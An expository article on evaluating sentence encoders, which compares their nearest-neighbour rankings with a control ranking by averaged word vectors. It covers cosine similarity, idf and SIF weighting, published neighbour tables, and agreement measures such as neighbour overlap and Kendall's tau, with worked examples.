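# Comparing a sentence encoder's nearest neighbours with a ranking by averaged word vectors

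## Sentence vectors and their nearest neighbours

A sentence encoder is a trained model that turns a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Sentences with similar meanings should get similar vectors, and search and clustering software relies on this. To see what an encoder has learned, researchers often pick a sentence and read the sentences whose vectors lie closest to it. These lists are harder to interpret than to produce, since two sentences can lie close together merely because they share words. Vectors for individual words, which are older than sentence encoders and easier to explain, provide the simplest baseline.

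### Word vectors and cosine similarity

A word vector, also called a static embedding, is a fixed list of numbers that represents one word and stays the same in every sentence. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace the idea to linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. In the most basic version, a program counts how often each word occurs within a few words of the target in a large body of text, and these counts form the target's vector. In Wikipedia, for example, "pie" occurs near "cherry" 442 times and "computer" only twice, while "pie" occurs near "digital" 5 times and "computer" 1,670 times.

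Later methods such as word2vec produce much shorter vectors, of 50 to 1,000 numbers. Word2vec trains a classifier to predict which words occur near each other, then uses the classifier's weights as the word vectors. The individual numbers no longer have a clear interpretation, but vectors that are close together still indicate related words. With vectors from GloVe, another widely used method, the words closest to "frog" include "frogs", "toad" and "lizard". A drawback of these methods is that each word has one fixed vector, so "mouse" has the same vector in a sentence about cheese as in a sentence about cursors.

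Closeness here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors **a** and **b** with N numbers each, the formula is

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{|\mathbf{a}|\,|\mathbf{b}|}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}b_i^2}}$$

The top of the fraction, the dot product, grows when both vectors have large values in the same positions. Dividing by the vectors' lengths keeps common words from scoring too high, since they occur near more words and so have longer vectors. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with three counts per word (for "pie", "data" and "computer"): "cherry" is (442, 8, 2), "digital" is (5, 1683, 1670) and "information" is (5, 3982, 3325). The cosine similarity of "information"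 to "cherry" is 0.018, and to "digital" it is 0.996.

### From a sentence to one vector

Most current encoders are transformers, neural networks that split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a vector for each token that depends on the other tokens. "Mouse" therefore gets different vectors in different sentences. The encoder then reduces a dozen or more token vectors to one, in a step called pooling. Mean pooling averages all of them. The main alternative keeps only the vector of one token, either a special marker at the start of the input or the last token. In a model that reads from left to right, the last token's vector is the only one that depends on the whole sentence.

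*Sentence-BERT* (2019) adapted the language model BERT so that its sentence vectors could be compared by cosine similarity. It tested the opening marker's vector, the mean of the token vectors, and the largest value in each position, and made the mean its default. The mean still performs well. In *EmbeddingGemma*, Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2025) describe a Google encoder with 308 million parameters that averages token vectors of 768 numbers and passes the result through two more linear steps. In their tests on a multilingual benchmark, mean pooling scored an average of 53.6 across task types, while the alternatives scored between 52.6 and 53.1. They found it counterintuitive that simple pooling, which has nothing to learn, tended to beat a version that learns how to combine the tokens. The choice can matter more for encoders built from large language models. *Resource-Efficient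 Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that, before any further training, an extra end marker did consistently worse than the sentence's own last token.

Averaging can lose information, since two quite different sets of token vectors may have the same mean. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) measured this kind of collapse on pairs of Wikipedia texts and found that encoders with contrastive training tend to show less of it than the pretrained models they are built on. For nomic-embed-text-v1.5, the paper's collapse score fell from 0.139 to 0.122.

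*Text2Token* (2025) calls contrastive training the dominant way to train sentence encoders. This method starts with pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Training adjusts the encoder so that the two vectors in a pair have a high cosine similarity to each other and a lower one to the vectors of other texts in the batch.

An encoder with mean pooling also averages vectors, but only after its token vectors have passed through many layers (24 in EmbeddingGemma), in which each one takes in information from the rest of the sentence, including word order. Word vectors don't include this information, because a word has the same vector in every sentence.

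### How a list of neighbours comes about

The procedure needs a corpus, an encoder and a query, which is the sentence under study. The encoder turns the query and every other sentence in the corpus (the candidates) into vectors. A program computes the cosine similarity between the query and each candidate and sorts the candidates from most to least similar. That order is the model ranking, and the candidates at the top are the query's nearest neighbours. Published tables usually print only the first neighbour.

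Comparing encoders by their nearest neighbours requires no labels or human ratings, so anyone can do it for any encoder on any corpus. *Situating Sentence Embedders with Nearest Neighbor Overlap* (2019) gives this as one reason to use the method. Another is that retrieval and clustering systems use nearest neighbours directly. The paper also warns that people often assume that sentences close together in the vector space are similar, which may not be true in practice.

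### Two published tables

Kiros, Zhu and colleagues (2015) printed the best-known early table of sentences and their nearest neighbours in *Skip-Thought Vectors*. Their encoder was a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and updates an internal state. The state after the last word serves as the sentence vector, without pooling. They trained the encoder on 74 million sentences from 11,038 books, mostly fiction, to produce vectors from which two other networks could reconstruct the previous and next sentences. For each of eight query sentences, the table shows the nearest neighbour by cosine similarity in a random sample of 500,000 sentences from the same books. They concluded from these eight pairs that the vectors "accurately capture semantics and syntax".

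The shortest pair runs as follows, with the shared words in bold:

| | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Query | "**i'll** take care of it," goodman **said**, taking the phonebook. |
| Nearest neighbour | "**i'll** do that," julia **said**, coming in. |

It is a good match. In both sentences somebody offers to do something, and both end with a name, "said" and a short phrase about what the speaker is doing. They share only two of their fifteen distinct words, so crude word matching doesn't seem to explain the match. But the shared words, "i'll" and "said", mark a line of dialogue in a novel, and "do" and "take", or "coming" and "taking", are the sort of words that have similar word vectors. This pair alone can't show how much of the match needed an encoder that reads words in order. Another query, about a man who could beat his enemies if he had a weapon, shares "if", "he", "had", "a" and "could" with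 its neighbour, but no nouns.

The same paper contains contrary evidence. Kiros and colleagues used a small classifier on top of the vectors to predict how closely related people would judge two sentences to be, on a scale from 1 to 5. For a pair in which a person on a motorcycle performs "acrobatics" in one sentence and "tricks" in the other, people gave 4.3 and the classifier predicted 4.4. When the second sentence instead had a performer tricking a person on a motorcycle, the human score dropped to 2.6 but the prediction stayed at 4.4. Kiros and colleagues acknowledged that the model missed some small differences in wording that change the meaning drastically, a weakness that none of the eight neighbour pairs would have revealed.

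Three years later Logeswaran and Lee (2018), in *An Efficient Framework for Learning Sentence Representations*, used a table of neighbours to argue that one encoder was better than another. Their model, Quick Thoughts, learned from adjacent sentences as Skip-Thought had, but instead of reconstructing the neighbouring sentence word by word it had to pick the right one out of a set, an early form of contrastive training. They searched a million Wikipedia sentences with both encoders, printed the results for nine randomly chosen queries, and judged their own neighbours "often more related to the query sentence". Most readers would probably agree. The words that each neighbour shares with its query suggest one reason why:

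| Query | Shared with Skip-Thought's neighbour | Shared with Quick Thoughts' neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Seizures may occur as the glucose falls further. | may, occur | seizures, may, glucose |
| He kept both medals in a biscuit tin. | he, kept, in | he, medals, a |
| The American alligator is the only known natural predator of the panther. | is, the, panther | the, American, alligator, is, of |
| The PCC, together with the retrosplenial cortex, forms the retrosplenial gyrus. | the | the, PCC, with, retrosplenial, cortex, forms |

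In all nine cases, the Quick Thoughts neighbour repeats at least one noun or main verb from the query, compared with five for Skip-Thought. A much simpler method might therefore have found many of the Quick Thoughts neighbours. The repetition doesn't make them wrong, since a sentence about the same part of the brain will naturally use the same name for it.

Logeswaran and Lee highlighted the first query. Its Quick Thoughts neighbour is "When brain glucose levels are sufficiently low, seizures may result", which puts the condition before the consequence, the reverse of the query. They took this as a sign that the encoder is less sensitive to how a sentence expresses its meaning. An average of word vectors has that property automatically, because it doesn't depend on word order.

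### What the tables leave open

Neither table includes the neighbours that a method that ignores word order would find for the same queries in the same corpus. A reader can therefore see that a neighbour is good, but not whether the encoder had to learn anything about sentences to find it. *Situating Sentence Embedders with Nearest Neighbor Overlap* gives an example that would show the difference. A method that uses only the set of words treats "John gave the book to Mary" and "Mary gave the book to John" as maximally similar, while a different encoder might rank "Mary gave the dictionary to John" higher. Such queries are rare in a random sample, though, and the two kinds of method may well agree on ordinary sentences.

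Hill, Cho and Korhonen (2016), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Sentences from Unlabelled Data*, came close to making this comparison. They took two of the Skip-Thought queries and printed their nearest neighbours under several models, among 500,000 sentences from the same collection of books. One model added up word2vec vectors, which gives the same cosine similarities as averaging them because the sum and the average point in the same direction. For a long sentence about a buzzing in the ears that grows "louder and louder", the nearest neighbour by summed word vectors was the one-word sentence "Louder." Skip-Thought's was about a pressure on the lungs and blurring vision. The two methods also gave different neighbours for the weapon query. More generally, Hill and colleagues observed that neighbours by summed word vectors tend to share many words with the query, while Skip-Thought's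 often share very few.

That is a point in Skip-Thought's favour on these two queries. But the same table includes their own model, FastSent, which also just adds up word vectors and ignores word order, but learned those vectors by predicting the words of adjacent sentences. For the weapon query, FastSent found a sentence about a man close enough to pick off his enemies "if he had his rifle and a mind to". This match is at least as good as Skip-Thought's, so a neighbour can resemble the query in situation as well as wording even when the model ignores word order.

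Their larger tests gave similar results. On SICK, a set of sentence pairs with human ratings of relatedness, cosine similarities from FastSent had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings, compared with 0.69 for summed word2vec vectors and 0.60 for Skip-Thought. On STS 2014, another such set, the figures were 0.64, 0.65 and 0.29. Hill and colleagues suggested that Skip-Thought's vectors may hold information that a plain cosine does not pick up, because training passes them through a further non-linear network. But a table of neighbours also relies on cosine, and by that measure the simple sums did better than Skip-Thought.

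As a control, we rank the same candidates again by the cosine similarity of their averaged word vectors to the query's, and compare this word-vector ranking with the model ranking. A neighbour near the top of both is weak evidence that the encoder has learned anything beyond the individual words. Better evidence is more likely to be found where the two rankings differ.

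## Ranking sentences by averaged word vectors

The word-vector ranking needs only a table with one vector for each word, not a neural network. A program looks up the vectors of the words in each sentence and averages them. It then sorts the candidates by cosine similarity to the query, as it would with an encoder's vectors.

In search, this score is called word centroid similarity. In *Evaluating the Impact of Word Embeddings on Similarity Scoring in Practical Information Retrieval*, Galke, Saleh and Scherp (2017) describe a typical way to prepare the text. They converted it to lower case, split it at non-word characters, and removed common English words such as "the". They also skipped any word that had no vector, because this had worked better in early trials than giving the word a random vector.

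### The score as a sum over word pairs

Suppose the query has m words with vectors **u**₁ to **u**ₘ, and a candidate has n words with vectors **v**₁ to **v**ₙ. Putting the two averages into the cosine formula gives

$$\cos(\bar{\mathbf{u}},\bar{\mathbf{v}})=\frac{\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\mathbf{u}_i\right)\cdot\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\mathbf{v}_j\right)}{\left|\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\mathbf{u}_i\right|\,\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\mathbf{v}_j\right|}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j}{\left|\sum_{i}\mathbf{u}_i\right|\,\left|\sum_{j}\mathbf{v}_j\right|}$$

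The factors 1/m and 1/n appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. The numerator is then the dot product of the two summed vectors, which equals the sum of the dot products of every word vector in the query with every word vector in the candidate, m × n pairs in all. The denominator is the product of the summed vectors' lengths. The query vector's length is the same for every candidate, so of the two lengths, only the candidate vector's affects the ranking.

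Nothing in the formula depends on where a word stands in its sentence, so two sentences made of the same words score exactly 1.

A word that occurs in both sentences is paired with itself and contributes its full squared length, **w**·**w** = |**w**|². If it occurs twice in each sentence, there are four such pairs, so it contributes four times as much. Two different but related words contribute part of that amount, in proportion to their cosine similarity. In the word2vec vectors that Galke and colleagues used, "car" and "automobile" have a cosine similarity of 0.58. If both vectors had length 1, "car" in the query would contribute 1 when paired with "car" in a candidate and 0.58 when paired with "automobile". Unrelated words, whose vectors are at right angles, contribute nothing.

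The length of the candidate's summed vector expands in the same way:

$$\left|\sum_{j}\mathbf{v}_j\right|^2=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{v}_k$$

The length of a candidate's averaged vector is large when the candidate's words have similar vectors. Dividing by this length lowers the candidate's score, and the loss can outweigh the gain from having words related to the query's.

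### The dog and the man

A small invented example shows all of this at once. It uses content words only, and each has a vector of four numbers and length 1:

| Word | Vector | Related word | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 0, 0) | hound | (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) |
| man | (0, 1, 0, 0) | person | (0, 0.8, 0, 0.6) |
| bit | (0, 0, 1, 0) | attacked | (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| sat | (0, 0, 0, 1) | | |

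The query is "the dog bit the man". Its summed vector is (1, 1, 1, 0), with a length of √3, or 1.73. The three candidates come out as follows:

| Candidate | Summed vector | Sum over word pairs | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "the man bit the dog" | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 3.0 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| C: "the dog sat by the man" | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 2.0 | 1.73 | 0.67 |
| B: "a hound attacked a person" | (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 1.8) | 2.4 | 2.27 | 0.61 |

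The sentence with the roles reversed gets a perfect score, and the only paraphrase, B, comes last. An encoder that had learned who did what to whom should rank B first. Measures of agreement between ranked lists can quantify how much two such orders differ.

B comes last even though its words are related to the query's. "Dog" and "hound", "man" and "person", and "bit" and "attacked" contribute 0.8 each, for a total of 2.4, which is more than the 2.0 that C gets for repeating "dog" and "man". B comes last because its three words also resemble one another. Each has 0.6 in the fourth position, where the query has zero, and the total of 1.8 makes B's summed vector about 30% longer than C's. Real word vectors have a similar problem.

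### Why frequent words dominate

The example leaves out "the" because it would dominate the scores. Suppose "the" had a vector of length 2, at right angles to all the others. Any candidate with two occurrences of "the" would then gain 16 from them (four pairs worth 4 each), while a perfect match on the three content words would add only 3. "The train left the station" would score 16/19, or 0.84, even though its content words are unrelated to the query's.

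Learned word vectors, like vectors of simple counts, are usually longer for frequent words. *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings* (Arora, Liang and Ma, 2017) attributes this to training, which fits the vectors' dot products to how often words occur near each other, even when they do so for reasons unrelated to meaning. As a result, averages of word vectors have very large components in directions that carry no meaning.

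Cosine similarity divides by vector length, so the lengths of two word vectors don't affect the result when single words are compared. For sentences, it divides by the length of each sentence's summed vector, but within that sum a long word vector still counts for more than a short one. Scaling every word vector to length 1 before averaging would help, though a repeated word such as "the" would still be counted each time it appears.

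### Stop words and inverse document frequency

The simplest correction is to drop the most frequent words, known as stop words, before averaging. In the train example, this lowers the score from 0.84 to 0. However, it gives each word either full weight or none, and many standard lists of stop words include "not".

Weighting is more gradual. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) surveys a number of schemes, most of which reduce a word's weight as its frequency rises. The oldest comes from search engines and uses inverse document frequency, or idf. With each sentence counted as a document, Arora and colleagues computed it as

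$$\mathrm{idf}(w)=\log\frac{1+N}{1+N_w}$$

where N is the number of sentences in the collection and N_w is the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million sentences, a word found in half of them gets a weight of 0.69 and a word found in 100 gets 9.2. The difference in effect is larger than these numbers suggest. Both sentences use the weighted vectors, so a shared word contributes its squared length times the *square* of its weight, and at equal length the rare word counts about 176 times as much as the common one.

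*Evaluation of Unsupervised Compositional Representations* (2018) uses log(N/(1 + N_w)), which gives a word that occurs in every sentence a slightly negative weight instead of the zero it gets from the version above.

### Smooth inverse frequency and the common direction

Arora and colleagues proposed a different weight, which they called smooth inverse frequency (SIF):

$$\text{weight}(w)=\frac{a}{a+p(w)}$$

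Here p(w) is the word's share of the words in a large body of text, and a is a small constant, 0.001 in the paper's main tests. A word that makes up 5% of the text, roughly as common as "the", gets a weight of 0.02. One that makes up 0.1% gets 0.5, and one that makes up 0.001% gets 0.99. Unlike idf, the weight levels off as words get rarer, so a rare word counts hardly more than a moderately uncommon one. If the content words in the train example are rare, SIF weights reduce its score from 0.84 to about 0.002.

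The choice of a and the source of the word frequencies mattered little. Values of a from 0.0001 to 0.001 worked best on the 2012 tests, and a much wider range still beat the plain average. Frequencies from a million words of Wikipedia gave almost the same results as frequencies from 800 billion words of web text.

The second step of their method deals with a direction that all the sentence vectors share. Suppose that every word vector has length 1, that a quarter of its squared length lies along one common direction, and that the rest is at right angles to every other word. Two different words then have a cosine similarity of only 0.25. But two ten-word sentences with no related words between them have a similarity of 0.77, because averaging preserves the common part and shrinks the distinctive parts, which point in different directions.

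To remove this direction, the method first computes weighted averages for a whole set of sentences. It then finds the first principal component of the set, the single direction **d** (of length 1) that accounts for most of the vectors' squared length, and subtracts from each sentence vector **s** whatever lies along it:

$$\mathbf{s}\leftarrow\mathbf{s}-(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{s})\,\mathbf{d}$$

On the SICK sentence pairs, the words closest to this direction included "just", "when", "even" and "while", which suggests that it mostly reflects grammar and common words. In the dog-and-man example, the fourth position plays a similar role. If it were the common direction of a large corpus, removing it would raise B, the paraphrase, from 0.61 to 1.00, tying it for first place with A, the reversed sentence. C would rise only to 0.82. No correction of this kind can put B ahead of A, because A has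 the same words as the query.

### What the corrections gain

Arora and colleagues tested the corrections on the semantic textual similarity (STS) tasks, yearly sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The table gives the correlation (times 100) between these ratings and the cosine similarities for averages of the same GloVe vectors. Each STS figure is the mean over that year's datasets.

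| Test | Plain average | With idf weights | With SIF weights and removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS 2012 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 56.2 |
| STS 2013 | 42.3 | 52.1 | 56.6 |
| STS 2014 | 54.2 | 63.8 | 68.5 |
| STS 2015 | 52.7 | 60.6 | 71.7 |
| SICK | 65.9 | 69.4 | 72.2 |

Both corrections beat the plain average in every row, though idf did better than SIF in 2012. But on MSRpar, one of the 2012 datasets, the full method reduced the correlation from 47.7 to 35.6.

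Much of the gain came from removing the common direction. With GloVe vectors, SIF weights alone improved on the plain average by about 5%, removal alone by 10%, and the two together by 13%. Arora and colleagues did not separate the two steps in their main comparison, and Karipbayeva, Sorokina and Assylbekov (2019) objected to this in *A Critique of the Smooth Inverse Frequency Sentence Embeddings*. When they removed the common direction from the plain averages too, the advantage of SIF weights shrank but remained statistically significant. They also found a contradiction in the probabilistic argument that Arora and colleagues had used to derive the weight. The argument uses an approximation that holds only for vectors close to zero, but applies it to vectors of length 1. The case for the weight therefore depends on its results and on the idea that frequent words reveal less about a sentence's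 subject.

A corrected average is usually a better control than a plain one. A plain average may rank candidates largely by their use of "the" and "of", and an encoder could produce a different ranking without having learned much. However, Arora and colleagues point out that SIF weights, one such correction, almost eliminate "not", which may help explain why their method did worse than recurrent networks at judging whether a film review was positive. If an encoder separates a sentence from its negation and the word-vector ranking does not, the weights may account for part of the difference.

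### Methods that count only exact matches

Researchers also use simpler controls, which count the words that sentences share and ignore words that are only related in meaning. The Jaccard index divides the number of distinct words that two sentences share by the total number of distinct words across the two sentences. It gives rare and common words the same weight.

Tf-idf is similar to averaging word vectors. It represents a text by a vector with one position for each word in the vocabulary. Each position holds the word's count in the text times its idf weight. Ranking by cosine similarity then follows the formula above, except that the vectors of two different words are always at right angles, so only exact matches contribute to the sum.

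BM25, a standard scoring method in search engines, also adds up idf weights for the query words that occur in a text. It adjusts the weights so that each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a match in a long text counts for less than a match in a short one.

Applied to the content words of the dog-and-man example, with equal idf weights for all words, the methods compare as follows:

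| Candidate | Averaged word vectors | Tf-idf | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "the man bit the dog" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C: "the dog sat by the man" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| B: "a hound attacked a person" | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

BM25 would also give B a score of zero. All four methods produce the same order here, but only the averaged vectors reflect B's relation to the query. In a large corpus, tf-idf and BM25 would tie B with every sentence that shares no words with the query, while the averaged vectors would rank it far above most of them.

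The Jaccard index therefore tests whether plain repetition of words could account for an encoder's neighbours. Tf-idf and BM25 do the same for repetition of the most informative words, and BM25 also adjusts for length. Averaged word vectors test for repetition and related words together. Running an exact-match method as well helps separate the two, because if a neighbour ranks high by averaged vectors and low by Jaccard, its high averaged-vector rank must come largely from related words.

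Galke and colleagues compared the two approaches as search methods on three document collections. Averages with idf weights were competitive with tf-idf and did 15% better on news articles. The test probably understated what word vectors can add, since it scored only documents that contained at least one query word. A document that used "automobile" but never "car" could not appear in the results for "car".

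### Averages against recurrent networks

Averaged word vectors are a useful control because they have been surprisingly hard to beat. In *Towards Universal Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings*, Wieting, Bansal and colleagues (2015) compared six ways of turning word vectors into a sentence vector. The simplest was the average, and the most complex was the LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory that helps it retain information over long sentences. They trained all six contrastively on three million pairs of phrases with similar meanings. For the average, this training could change only the word vectors.

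On phrases like those in the training data, the methods were almost equal, with correlations of 60.0 for the average and 61.3 for the better of two LSTMs. On full sentences from other sources, the average scored much higher, with 70.9 on STS 2014 and 75.8 on STS 2015, against 59.8 and 63.9 for the better LSTM. When Wieting and colleagues grouped the sentence pairs by length, the average scored higher in every group, including pairs of at most four words. The LSTMs' lack of training on longer sentences therefore doesn't fully explain the gap.

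Averaging word vectors did not always give the best results. When the models were trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, the best LSTM got 89.2% right and the averaging model got 83.0%.

Kenter, Borisov and de Rijke (2016), in *Siamese CBOW*, also adjusted word vectors to suit averaging, but without pairs of known paraphrases. They trained the vectors to raise the cosine similarity between a sentence's average and those of the sentences before and after it, using the same collection of books used to train Skip-Thought. Siamese CBOW's averages had the highest correlation with human ratings on 14 of 20 STS datasets, ahead of both Skip-Thought and averages of ordinary word2vec vectors. All the methods did poorly on the two datasets whose paired sentences shared the fewest words, about 7%. Siamese CBOW's correlations were only 0.23 and 0.22, and no method did better than 0.35.

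Averaged word vectors, which ignore word order, may do so well on these tests because the tests hardly require it. Arora and colleagues checked this by training and testing LSTMs on sentences with shuffled words. On SICK, one LSTM's correlation with human ratings fell from 85.5 to 77.2, and another's from 83.4 to 79.4. Word order mattered, but both networks kept more than 90% of their score without it.

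### Static vectors since 2025

Transformers have since overtaken both kinds of model. *StaRSE* (2026), which presents a compact word-vector method for Russian, acknowledges that encoders with context-dependent token vectors now give the strongest sentence representations. Averaging methods have also improved, partly by drawing on these encoders.

In *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation*, Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues (2025) started from GTE-base, a transformer encoder. For each of 150,000 English words, they ran 100 sentences containing the word through the encoder and averaged the vectors it received, which gave one fixed vector per word. They then represented a large set of sentences by averaging their word vectors, computed the principal components of these sentence vectors, discarded the first seven and kept the next 256. Finally, they adjusted the word vectors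 to bring the cosine similarities between sentence vectors closer to those of GTE-base. The final method still computes a sentence's vector as a plain average of its word vectors.

The table compares these averages with averages of fastText vectors, an older, widely used set, and with two transformers. SimCSE is an influential encoder from 2021. The first three rows give correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100. The last two rows give mean scores on MTEB, a large benchmark that also includes tasks such as classification, clustering and search.

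| Test | fastText average | Wada and colleagues' average | SimCSE | GTE-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS 2015 | 73.0 | 83.1 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| SICK | 60.1 | 68.0 | 80.8 | 79.4 |
| BIOSSES (biomedical sentences) | 63.0 | 80.3 | 68.4 | 83.6 |
| MTEB, 33 sentence-level datasets | 53.7 | 63.8 | 62.8 | 71.5 |
| MTEB, all 56 datasets | 43.1 | 52.0 | 48.9 | 64.1 |

SimCSE remained ahead on nine of ten sentence-similarity datasets, by 1.4 to nearly 13 points, with the largest gap on SICK. The new averages beat it clearly on biomedical sentences and narrowly on the sentence-level part of MTEB. GTE-base, the source of these vectors, stayed well ahead of the averages on both parts of MTEB. An average of fixed word vectors can therefore now match a transformer that was a leading model a few years earlier, but not the better recent ones. The new vectors are a less independent control than GloVe or fastText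 because they retain some of what GTE-base learned from whole sentences.

Wada and colleagues found that their procedure had made the vectors of articles, prepositions and numerals much shorter relative to those of nouns, so the training had produced something like SIF weights without a formula. FastText, by contrast, gives articles fairly long vectors. The discarded components seemed to reflect style more than meaning. An email's position along the first discarded component had a correlation of −0.63 with people's ratings of its formality.

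### How closely averages follow shared words

Since a shared word contributes its full squared length, one might expect a ranking by averaged vectors to be little more than a ranking by lexical overlap. Singh and Agarwal (2026), in *Iterated Integrals as Lexical Fingerprints*, measured the connection. They trained word2vec vectors on about 100,000 sentences, mostly from books, and averaged them for the sentences of STS 2012. They then correlated the cosine distance between sentences (1 minus the cosine similarity) with the Jaccard distance between their sets of words (1 minus the Jaccard index), and did the same for three trained encoders:

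| Method | Correlation with word Jaccard distance | Correlation with character tf-idf distance |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word2vec vectors | 0.66–0.68 | 0.55–0.56 |
| MiniLM | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Qwen | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Text2Vec | 0.52 | 0.46 |

A correlation of 0.68 means that lexical overlap accounts for a little under half of the variation in the averages' distances (0.68² = 0.46). The rest comes from related words, repeated words and differences in vector length. As expected, lexical overlap correlates more strongly with the averages' distances than with the encoders', but the correlation for MiniLM is not much weaker. These results come from one benchmark and one small set of word vectors, and they describe sentence pairs in general. The correlation could be weaker or stronger among a query's nearest neighbours, where most candidates share some words with the query.

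The order changes in the last column, which measures overlap in strings of three to five characters. MiniLM and Qwen follow this overlap more closely than the averages do. One likely reason is that these encoders split words into pieces, so "biting" and "bites" may share a piece, while a table of word vectors lists them separately. An encoder can therefore respond to spelling in ways that the word-vector ranking does not capture.

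## Comparing the two rankings

To compare an encoder with averaged word vectors, a program picks some queries from a corpus, ranks all the other sentences by both methods and measures how closely the two rankings agree. A person then reads the sentences that the two methods rank differently.

The fullest example is still *Situating Sentence Embedders with Nearest Neighbor Overlap* (2019), in which Lin and Smith introduced neighbour overlap as a way to compare encoders with one another. Eight of their 21 encoders were plain averages of word vectors, so the results also show how trained encoders compare with this control.

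### Preparing the corpus and the queries

The corpus should contain good matches for the queries. If only one sentence mentions a bobsled race, a query about that race has no close neighbours, and both methods return weak matches in a more or less arbitrary order. Lin and Smith used a year of newswire text from seven news sources. These sources reported the same events, so a sentence about a German team winning a World Cup bobsled race was likely to have a counterpart in another source's report.

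The drawback of such a corpus is repetition. In the full news collection, 23% of the sentences were exact duplicates. A copy of the query gets a score of 1 from every method, and ten copies of a good neighbour take up ten places in both lists. Either would raise the measured agreement between two methods that otherwise have little in common. Lin and Smith removed the duplicates, which left about 8 million sentences. Lightly edited copies are harder to catch. In *Topic Is Not Agenda*, a study of scientific abstracts, Yoo (2026) also merged near-duplicates, such as the preprint and published version of the same paper. The program must also exclude the query from its own neighbours, or the query will come first in both lists.

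Queries are best drawn at random before anyone sees their neighbours, because someone who chooses them afterwards can make almost any encoder look good. Lin and Smith drew theirs from the opening sentences of news articles, which averaged 30.7 tokens. Their results therefore describe long sentences full of names and figures, and short lines of dialogue might give different results.

The search is fast. Once the vectors were stored, comparing 100 queries with all 8 million sentences took 30 to 60 seconds on two 12-core processors. Approximate search methods scale better but miss some neighbours, which can lower the overlap between two lists that would match under exact search. In Lin and Smith's trials, one such method recovered about 96% of the true neighbours and led to similar conclusions.

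The comparison uses only the order of the candidates, because the cosine values from the two methods are not on a common scale. Averaged word vectors may give two unrelated sentences a similarity of 0.77, as in the earlier example of a common direction, while an encoder gives the same pair 0.2. Recent work on large models supports this choice. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes a study by Gröger and colleagues, who corrected several measures of similarity between models for chance agreement and found that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

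### Neighbour overlap

Let W be the set of the k nearest candidates to a query q by averaged word vectors, and M the set of the k nearest by the encoder. Neighbour overlap is the share that the two sets have in common:

$$\text{overlap}_k(q)=\frac{|W_k(q)\cap M_k(q)|}{k}$$

The overlap score is 0 when the sets share no items and 1 when they are identical. An encoder's score is the average over all queries.

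In the dog-and-man example, the query was "the dog bit the man". Averaged word vectors ranked A ("the man bit the dog") first, C ("the dog sat by the man") second and B ("a hound attacked a person") last. Suppose an encoder has learned who did what to whom and ranks the sentences B, A, C. At k = 1, the top-k sets are {A} and {B}, so the overlap is 0. At k = 2, they are {A, C} and {A, B}, so the overlap is 1/2. At k = 3, the overlap is 1, as it would be for any two orders of three candidates.

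Overlap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of candidates. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calculates the overlap expected by chance. If two sets of vectors are unrelated, every set of k candidates is equally likely to be the nearest, so the expected overlap is k divided by the number of candidates. For the dog and the man at k = 2, that is 2/3, so the overlap of 1/2 is below chance. In a real corpus, chance overlap is negligible. With k = 10, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) puts it at about 0.01 for 1,024 items and 0.00001 for a million.

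When chance agreement is so low, though, almost any agreement looks impressive. *Back into Plato's Cave*, which compares image models with text models, warns against this reading. In a collection of 15 million items, the models' agreement was about 800 times the chance level, yet the paper treats an overlap of around 1% as a sign of only partial, coarse agreement. Two methods could reach that overlap by recognising only a query's general topic. Suppose each picks ten neighbours at random from the 1,000 sentences on that topic. In a corpus of a million sentences, their overlap would average 1%, a thousand times the chance level.

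Some studies use "overlap" to mean the Jaccard index of the two sets of neighbours (shared neighbours divided by all distinct ones), which gives lower values. If two lists of 50 share 25 neighbours, the overlap is 25/50, or 0.5, but the Jaccard index is 25/75, or 0.33. For a single query, an overlap of o corresponds to a Jaccard index of o/(2 − o).

### Taking the order into account

Neighbour overlap ignores the order within the top k. Kendall's tau uses the whole order. It goes through every pair of candidates and checks whether both rankings put the same one first. With N candidates there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and if the rankings agree on P of them and disagree on Q,

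$$\tau=\frac{P-Q}{N(N-1)/2}$$

Tau is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The three sentences about the dog and the man form three pairs. Both rankings put A ahead of C, but the word vectors put A and C ahead of B, while the encoder puts B ahead of both. The rankings agree on one pair and disagree on two, so tau is (1 − 2)/3, or −1/3.

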